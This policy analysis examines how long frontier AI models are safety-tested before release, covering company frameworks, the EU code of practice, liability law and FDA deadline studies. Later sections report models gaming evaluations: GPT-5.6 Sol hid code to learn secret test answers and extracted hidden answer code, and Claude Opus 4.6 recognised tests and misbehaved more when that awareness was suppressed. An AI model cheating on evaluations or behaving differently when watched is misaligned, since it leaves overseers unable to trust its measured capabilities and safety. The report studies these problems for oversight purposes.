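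A week of tests on GPT-4o was therefore compatible with the published framework if the team completed the required tests and had a sound basis for the score. The best argument for a breach is the claim by Fortune's source that the team had not finished verifying its results at launch. That argument is weak unless an internal document specified how much verification a score needed, and no such document is public. There is better evidence that OpenAI fell short on publication, because it promised a scorecard in the framework but said at launch only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category.

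Sixteen companies announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, eight days after GPT-4o's launch, so the commitments did not apply to that release. The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model "before deploying that model or system" and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI welcomed the commitments the same day and repeated its own rule against releasing models that scored above medium. The commitments covered o1 and o3, but they let each company decide how long to test and called for outside evaluations only as appropriate.

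Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limited how long the company could go without testing its models, but it set no minimum length for a round of tests. The first version required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. From October 2024, the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of such improvements.

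The policy also relied less on the final round of testing than OpenAI's did. Anthropic aimed to set its warning scores low enough that a model just below them would still be safe at the next scheduled test. With a wide enough margin, a developer can test a version from several weeks before release instead of the final one, as long as the model does not improve faster than the margin allows. Anthropic promised to seek advice from outside experts but not to give them a set amount of time, so the brief outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not break this policy.

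A developer can also avoid a rule by deciding that a model falls outside it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The company's earlier release of deep research is harder to justify this way, because the tool came out weeks before its safety report, and that report described the tool as a frontier model.

### The European figure of 20 business days

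The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how they can do so. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluation team needs, including access to the model, information about it, computing power, staff, and enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, as an example of a period appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

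Systemic risks are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The code requires adequate time for both a developer's own evaluation teams and independent ones.

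The safety chapter is meant for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion), according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight leading developers with the code, and four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list. The Act still applies to these four if they offer such models in Europe, but they can try to comply another way.

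Signatories get an easier way to show that they comply with the Act. CSET describes this as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code also follows the law. But by the code's own terms, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could give its testers 20 business days and still face questions about whether its evaluation was good enough.

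The code has two exceptions to the requirement for independent evaluators. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must have no other known differences that would materially increase it. A company might use this exception for a small update, but would struggle to use it for a flagship model it advertises as much more capable than the last.

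The second exception applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception does not obviously cover a company that found qualified evaluators but gave them five days.

Developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. A team that tested a model thoroughly in March might only need to check what has changed by May. This rule is sensible, but it means that outsiders can't judge compliance from the length of the final round of testing alone.

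The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

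The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He represents AI developers in their dealings with the regulator, so he has first-hand knowledge but may not be neutral.

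### Whether a week met the European standard

A week has five business days, a quarter of the code's figure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists several testing periods of about a week after the Act's duties began. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release, and tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days that November. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. An AI model compiled most of the list, and its publisher only spot-checked it, so these dates are less reliable than those taken directly from the developers' reports.

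The same list shows that a longer window was possible. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the model's release on 7 August, although METR's evaluation took only three weeks. METR's figure of three weeks for o3 matches the 15 days in OpenAI's system card if OpenAI counted working days. On either count, the o3 tests were shorter than the code's example, but the code did not yet exist.

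Allowing fewer than 20 business days for testing does not automatically breach the code. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the code "requires" at least that long for most evaluations, but its wording is weaker. The time must be appropriate to the risk, the method and how new the method is, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of what is usually appropriate. An evaluator who only needs to run a finished test might do good work in a week. According to miclchen, AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

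A developer can't rely too heavily on the word "example", however, because the signatories also agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that routinely allowed a quarter of the usual time would have to show that most of its evaluations were unusually quick to do.

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the hardest case to reconcile with the code, which says that evaluators should have time to design their tests. Apollo gave no formal assessment before the release because it needed new experiments and expected them to take significant time to develop.

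Anthropic could reply that other evaluators examined the same risk, since the code does not require every outside group to reach a conclusion. The UK institute tested the model for sabotage, but it had only three working days. Anthropic's own staff had longer, and the company had tested several earlier versions. The short periods given to outside testers therefore suggest that Anthropic did not comply with the code, but the AI Office would need to know what each team was supposed to test and how much earlier work still applied to establish this. Signatories must regularly record any departures from their own frameworks and the reasons for them, which should help the office distinguish a deliberate breach from a misjudgement.

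### California's different approach

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

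The law doesn't set a length for testing. It mainly makes companies legally answerable for their own promises. The state can act if a developer's framework guarantees outside testers four weeks and the developer gives them one. But it has very little to enforce if the framework promises outside testing only "when available and feasible", as OpenAI's does.

This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones carry more legal risk. The law partly offsets that incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can still weaken a promise, but it has to disclose the change.

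### The promise to test specially trained models

The strongest public claim that OpenAI broke one of its own rules concerns which models it tested. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on both ordinary models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible, testers would train it further on specialised virology material and measure how much it improved. An attacker able to retrain the model could do the same, so a test without this step may underestimate the danger.

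The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had run one kind of test promised in its written policy only on older, less capable models. If they were right, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 were all released without it. A hurried company is likely to drop this kind of test, because preparing the data, hiring specialists and training the model take time and money.

OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training. That doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI broke its own promise, which it could do with or without an industry standard. If OpenAI had run the missing tests, the simplest reply would have been to say so.

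OpenAI has better defences. It labelled the framework a beta version, and the promise described a general approach without saying that every model would receive every kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI also tested versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, which removes one obstacle an attacker would face but adds no specialist knowledge. A manager who read the promise as an aim might sincerely have thought these tests were enough.

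OpenAI dropped the promise from its framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. Testers had therefore done much of their work on o3 while the promise was still in force. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy with the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

The timing does not prove that OpenAI changed the framework to excuse the o3 tests, though it looks bad. The company had been preparing a new version of the framework for some time. It also had not given up such tests altogether. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained worst-case versions of the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, which shows that OpenAI could do the work when it thought the risk justified the time.

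This complaint comes closer to a documented violation than any other about OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025. It would be a violation if the promise applied to each new model and the people who left out the tests knew that. The violation would be situational if they left out the tests because the schedule was too tight, and optimising if they could have done the tests but preferred to save money or beat a rival. No public evidence settles what they knew or why they left out the tests.

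### The use of checkpoints

The other claim is that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released models that differed from them. A former member of its technical staff told the Financial Times that this was bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The 2023 framework is ambiguous about whether this was allowed. OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models", which sounds like the models it releases. But it also promised new tests at every doubling of effective compute, which suggests that one set of results could cover later versions until the next doubling. If so, OpenAI could test a checkpoint, train it a little further and release it without repeating the tests.

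That reading is reasonable for the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. A model at 90 per cent of this stage is usually very similar to the finished one. The reading is less convincing for the later stage, when developers teach the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. This stage can change a model's behaviour substantially while adding little to the total computing power used. A checkpoint with only 70 per cent of this later training could therefore be well within the limit and still be a poor guide to the released model.

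OpenAI's answer may be true of some models and not others. The o3-mini card showed which results came from a near-final version, while the o1 card made it harder to judge how closely the tested version matched the released one. OpenAI could support its general answer by publishing a few scores for the tested checkpoint and the released model side by side.

This claim is weaker than the one about fine-tuning. Testing a checkpoint breached the framework only on the stricter reading, and it can be good practice if it gives testers more time.

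### The test in India

A reported incident from 2022 would be a clearer violation. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft disputed the account when it first appeared.

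If the report is accurate, the company skipped a required step, which was getting the board's approval for the test. That is true however many days of testing would have been enough. The reason is still unclear. The people who started the test may have been in a hurry, which would make it a situational violation. They may have thought that a small trial did not need approval, which would be a mistake about the rule. Or they may not have known about the rule, which would be unintentional non-compliance.

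With GPT-4o, by contrast, the preparedness team ran its tests and the internal review group received results. The complaint was that the company did both too fast, but its written rules did not define "too fast".

### Fault without a numbered rule

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. A judge or jury decides afterwards what reasonable care required, so a court can find that a company was careless even if no written rule set a minimum amount of testing.

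The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings broadcast by radio. No law required tugs to carry working radios, and most owners did not supply them, but the court still held these two tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can fall behind what ordinary prudence requires. A developer that gives its testers one week therefore can't defend the schedule only by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

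In a later case, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that three more weeks of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion harm by 3 percentage points. The expected benefit is $30 million, so skipping the tests would be negligent. If the tests reduced the chance by only 1 point, the expected benefit would be $10 million and skipping them would not be negligent. Nobody knows these numbers precisely for a real model, so in practice lawyers would mostly use the formula to work out what to argue about.

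For GPT-4o, a claimant could argue that the burden was small because OpenAI had an earlier, already tested version ready to launch. The employees' complaints would help show that managers knew a week might be too short.

The best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. They alleged that OpenAI had brought the model's launch forward to beat Google, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who asked for more time. These claims closely follow press reports from 2024, so the complaint does not independently confirm them. In October 2025 the parents also alleged that OpenAI had knowingly weakened its safeguards for conversations about suicide, which moved their case from carelessness towards deliberate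 choice. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

More families have sued since. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes an October 2026 case brought by the parents of Bowen Wan, who allege that GPT-4o encouraged their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. The case joined a coordinated group of product liability claims over the model. OpenAI called it heartbreaking but had not yet answered in court, and the allegations are unproven.

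The Wan complaint also shows how a company's own rules can become evidence. OpenAI's published guidelines made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users could not override, but gave less weight to guidance on regulated medical advice. The parents argue that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". It helps their case if OpenAI had built a similar safeguard for another purpose, and they do not have to show that the law required this particular one.

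Florida's attorney general has requested an injunction that would require a third party to approve OpenAI's safety standards. If a court granted it, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether those standards were adequate. The injunction would also impose a rule on future releases, whereas families who sue for damages can ask a court to judge a past one.

Causation is a serious difficulty for claims based on rushed testing, because a claimant in a negligence case must usually show that more care would have prevented the harm. The tests that OpenAI ran in a week were for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons. Three more weeks of those tests would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o would respond to a distressed teenager over several months. The Raines would need to show that OpenAI cut short more relevant tests, or that it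 would have run such tests if it had taken more time. A design defect claim partly avoids this problem, because the court can ask whether GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous regardless of how long OpenAI tested it.

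## What a shorter testing window fails to find

Anyone who blames a harm on rushed testing has to say what longer testing would have found. If the search for a danger can be automated, a developer with enough computers may find as much in a week as it once found in a month. Testers can find other dangers only by following up earlier results, and those steps have to happen in order.

### Steps that have to wait

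Testers run the model, read what it did, work out why it failed, improve the prompts or tools, and run it again. Many runs within a round can happen at the same time. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each of the 89 tasks in one programming benchmark 15 times, and a company with enough machines could run nearly all of those 1,335 attempts in parallel. But the next round has to wait, because testers can't fix a prompt until they know what was wrong with it.

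Anthropic's automated audit of the same model ran many AI auditors at once, and each round built on the last. Running all thousand or so investigations in a single round would have been faster, but no auditor could have followed up on another's findings.

As a rough guide, the main steps compare like this:

| Step | Do more computers help? | Do more staff help? | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
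| Running a fixed set of tests | A lot | A little | The slowest single run |
| Reading the results | Somewhat, if another model sorts them first | Yes | The end of the run |
| Improving elicitation | Somewhat | A little | An explanation of the failures |
| Designing a new kind of test | A little | Somewhat | Evidence that the old kind does not work |
| Asking human participants again later | No | No | The calendar |
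| Retraining the model and checking the fix | Somewhat | A little | A confirmed problem |

The slow steps limit how much a developer can gain from speeding up the fast ones. Suppose a round takes four days, one to run the tests and three to read the results and improve the prompts. Ten times the computing power cuts the round to 3.1 days, so testers complete only 29 per cent more rounds in the same period. If running the tests took three of the four days, the same increase would cut the round to 1.3 days, and testers would complete about three times as many. OpenAI's claim that automation made shorter tests sufficient therefore depends on how much of the old schedule was spent running tests. AI auditors can also speed up the slow steps by taking over some of the reading and planning.

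Later rounds of testing can change a model's score a great deal or hardly at all. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score compared with the standard one. On a set of 500 programming problems, a prompt telling the model to work more thoroughly raised its score only from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent. A tester who has to stop after the first round doesn't know how much later rounds would have changed the score.

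A deadline can also rule out ideas before anyone tries them. OpenAI told outside reviewers of its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss to recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That excluded anything that needed a month, even though OpenAI had postponed the launch to allow more testing. METR made 17 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six for additional evaluations. The difference may arise because new tests take longer than improvements to existing ones, but all 17 recommendations were supposed to fit the schedule, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving some out.

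### One to three weeks, or four and more

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators who have one to three weeks can try basic prompts, shared tools and public benchmarks. These often show only obvious weaknesses and roughly what the model can do. Evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, the figure in the EU code, they can do this work and repeat their tests often enough for reliable statistics.

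The most serious of these limits may be losing the chance to rerun a failed test. Suppose a model fails a hacking task because the testing software cut off its answer. A tester with two weeks left can repair the software and try again, but one with a day left may have to record a failure, which looks like evidence that the model is safe.

Longer testing can also uncover errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the gpt-oss review, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

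Charnock and colleagues base their case on what the work involves and do not measure what testers miss. They also assume the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the extra labour, which a developer could buy, and how much from the extra weeks.

Better access to the model can make up for some of the lost time. A tester who can only prompt it may need thousands of attempts to see a rare dangerous answer once. If the tester can also see the probability of each possible next word, they can often estimate the risk from far fewer attempts.

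Evaluators need time to use additional access, and detailed technical information is of little use if they can't read it before launch. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 business days at all three of their access levels. They acknowledge that this may delay releases and that the model may change substantially in the meantime.

### How the odds change with time: an illustration

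Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a Financial Times anecdote that testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. A simple calculation based on this anecdote shows how much the length of testing could matter.

Suppose a model has one hidden danger, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day of the search. If they need 60 days on average, their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/60), where e is about 2.718. The last column below assumes that better tools make them five times as fast.

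| Testing window | Chance of finding the danger | Chance at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 44% |
| 28 days (20 business days) | 37% | 90% |
| 180 days | 95% | Over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a team working five times as fast does better in one week than a slow team does in four, so OpenAI's argument about efficiency could be right in principle. But to match the slow team's six months in one week, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Even a fivefold speed-up is a generous assumption, because more computing power alone could produce it only if computing already took up at least 80 per cent of the testing time.

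Long windows are less reassuring if a model has several hidden dangers. If a model had ten independent dangers that were equally hard to find, testers working at the original speed would find about one in a week and between three and four in four weeks. Even after 180 days, there would be a 40 per cent chance that they had missed at least one.

None of these percentages is an estimate for a real model. The formula assumes that the danger is present throughout, that testers work equally hard every day, and that they neither improve with practice nor run out of ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, however, the company had been testing and improving the model and its safeguards since training finished in August 2022, so it could have removed some dangers and introduced others. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, because the outside experts worked on GPT-4 only occasionally.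 Two months may have included only a few days of work by the person who found the problem.

The 60-day figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on one event. Even if every other assumption held, a single discovery on day 60 would be consistent with a true average anywhere from 16 days to more than six years (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The chance of success in one week could then be anywhere from 35 per cent down to 0.3 per cent. The source also probably mentioned this discovery because it came late, since a danger found on the second day would have been a weak argument for longer testing.

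### GPT-4o's persuasiveness

The most specific claim that a short test missed something comes from a reported post-launch analysis in which GPT-4o scored above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI blamed that result on flawed tests.

Either the tests before launch produced a false negative, in a week when researchers reportedly had no time to double-check their results, or the later analysis was a false alarm, as OpenAI maintains. In both cases, OpenAI had conflicting answers to a safety question and got the second only after releasing the model. A longer testing window might have let it find the conflict earlier and work out which test was at fault.

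OpenAI might still have released GPT-4o after a worse result on persuasion, because the framework blocked a launch only if the model's danger score was above "medium." OpenAI has not published the analysis, and the journalists who reported on it did not say how far the model exceeded the standard.

Persuasion may also be hard to test before release, however long the testing window. An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI told Fortune (2025) anonymously that it is difficult to evaluate at that stage. Testers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but they can't easily measure the effects of millions of people using the model for months. Even the simpler measurement takes time. In its study of GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI questioned participants again after a week, so a team with nine days would have had to finish the first interviews by the second day.

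The same researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. If so, three more weeks of testing would have helped little with this danger. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that giving deception a lower priority was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

### Why Apollo could not assess Claude Opus 4.6

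Of all the testers, Apollo Research came closest to saying what it would have needed more time for. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no extreme misalignment, meaning seriously harmful behaviour that the developer had not intended. But Opus 4.6 often mentioned that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so Apollo declined to draw a conclusion without new experiments.

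Another month of running the original tests would not have helped, because the model's good behaviour in them was hard to interpret. Apollo needed time to design different tests, and even those might have failed, since nobody has a proven way to make a test indistinguishable from real use.

In three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute gave the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. Guessing would be right half the time. The new model was better at recognising tests but less likely to mention them, so a hurried tester who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that it was less aware of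 being tested.

Anthropic's staff could investigate further because they could change the model's internal workings. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with being tested, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often. An outsider who can only ask the model questions cannot run this experiment, however long the testing window is.

### When the model cheats on the test

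METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that factors other than time can limit a test. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, another version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's unedited written reasoning. But the model cheated so much that METR could not produce a measurement it considered robust.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model found ways to score well without doing the work. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests used to mark them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with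 the same software.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

Excluding runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise. The resulting interval ranges from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything near 270 hours, so the highest figure also means little.

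More attempts at the same tasks would not have shown which of these counts was correct. METR could have made progress by closing the loopholes or rewording the instructions, which it thinks can affect how often a model cheats. That work takes time, but testers could do much of it before a new model exists, whereas they can't study the model's particular failures until they have it. METR does not say how long it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the window may have been short, but the obstacle it described was not a lack of time.

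METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator can therefore reach a sensible judgement when its main measurement fails, but this judgement depended partly on the developer's own figures.

Traditional evaluations before release cannot answer some questions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have become safer or only better at avoiding detection. METR says telling these apart requires "deep access to internal systems", which these evaluations do not provide.

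### The comparison that would settle it

To find out what short tests miss, researchers could give the same version of a model to several equally skilled teams, randomly assigning some teams one week and the others eight. Each team would write its verdict without seeing the others'. The researchers would then compare which dangers each group found and, more importantly, whether the additional findings would have changed the decision to release the model. They would need to repeat this with several models, since any one model might have no serious danger to find.

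Nobody has a complete list of the dangers in a real model, so the eight-week teams could also miss some. Researchers could avoid this problem by training known flaws into a model, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

A cheaper version needs only one team with a long window. The team would write a sealed verdict after five business days and another after twenty, then publish both. This would add little work beyond writing the first verdict. The comparison would be slightly biased against short windows, because a team that knows it has four weeks may leave its most revealing tests until later.

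Charnock and colleagues cite no experiment of this kind in their case for longer windows, and OpenAI has not published one for o3. The closest public examples arose by accident. With Astra, the extra weeks of testing strengthened OpenAI's finding, but the first few days had already raised concern, so the short test did not produce a false negative.

Earlier testing seems to have missed a danger in Claude Opus 4.5. While preparing to release Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a small pilot in which the new model operated an ordinary computer desktop. In one case, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse that appeared in the pilot were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Anthropic then ran the same pilot on Opus 4.5, which it had already released, and got similar results. Another month of testing Opus 4.5 before release could still have missed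 this weakness if the tests had not included desktop tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

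## Studies that measure what deadlines do to safety and quality

Researchers have not run an experiment on how deadlines affect the safety testing of AI models, but they have measured how deadlines affect drug regulators and, less precisely, software developers. The drug studies provide better evidence because regulators record the date of every approval, and doctors and manufacturers report harms for years afterwards.

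A company finishes most of the testing on a new drug before a regulator sees it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that trials in people typically last five to ten years and that an application can run to 100,000 pages. The regulator decides whether to approve the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. A hurried reviewer could therefore approve a dangerous drug, or a useful one at an unsafe dose.

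### The FDA's review clock

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted target review times of six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month target was cut to 10 months from 1997. The FDA aimed to meet the targets for nine in ten applications.

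According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law required the FDA to meet these deadlines. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing them put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. Once a deadline had passed, the agency had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards the target.

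The deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter's team examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the new system, the approval rate among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. No such peak existed before the Act. Approvals of other drugs bunched at 12 months, and then at 10 after the deadline moved.

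### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before their review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the finding in the same journal that year.

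The 2012 study examined the same question over a longer period, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with those approved at any other time. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the company's experience, priority status and how many drugs already treated the same condition.

The odds of a later safety withdrawal (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 6.9 times as high for the last-minute drugs as for other drugs. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 12 per cent of the last-minute ones would be. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The published standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 32 times the odds, or 3 to 39 per cent of last-minute drugs on the same assumption.

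Last-minute drugs had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and received about 70 per cent more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of these drugs, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed these results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they wrote that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, which are other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship.

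A later FDA study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), reached a similar conclusion. It found that priority drugs, and drugs approved with a boxed warning, were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily measured facts about the review generally did not predict these problems. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, reported that one of those facts was how close to its target date the FDA approved the drug.

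The FDA's researchers know its records better than outsiders do, but they were also defending their employer. Their later study had little power to detect an effect on withdrawals, because only 11 of its 200 or so drugs had been withdrawn. If the FDA had approved half of the drugs near the deadline, and eight of the 11 withdrawals came from that half, the ratio would be nearly three to one. Yet chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. A null result from so few cases therefore does not rule out a large effect. The 2012 estimate also depends on few withdrawals, so correcting the dates of two or three withdrawn drugs could change it a great deal.

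*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) partly avoids the problem by combining several kinds of safety event. It followed 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32 per cent of them had at least one such event. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. This supports Carpenter's side with different data and a smaller, much more precise estimate.

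This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the harm. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug that raises awkward questions takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. Drugs approved at the last minute might then have more problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to account for this by matching drugs on their known characteristics, and by comparing last-minute approvals with pre-Act approvals made at the same point in the review. Both checks supported their result, but neither can rule out differences that nobody recorded.

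### December, month-ends and holidays

Cohen and her co-authors avoided much of this difficulty by studying dates with no official significance for a drug's review. The FDA's targets run from the day a company applies, so they fall throughout the year, and the agency's financial year ends in September. Yet 15 per cent of the American approvals in their data, which cover 1980 to 2016, came in December, compared with the roughly 8.5 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly. In the other countries they studied, including Japan, China and several in Europe, the figure was 21 per cent.

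Approvals also rose in the last days of each month and before holidays. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. The researchers conclude that regulators were finishing pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects. The table compares these results with those of the other two studies. The intervals for Carpenter and colleagues and for Cohen and colleagues are calculated from the published standard errors.

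| Study | Drugs approved | Outcome | Ratio to other drugs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | Within two months before the deadline | Safety withdrawal | 6.9 (1.5 to 32), odds |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Within two months before the deadline | New black-box warning | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7), odds |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Within two months before the deadline | Number of safety alerts | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6) |
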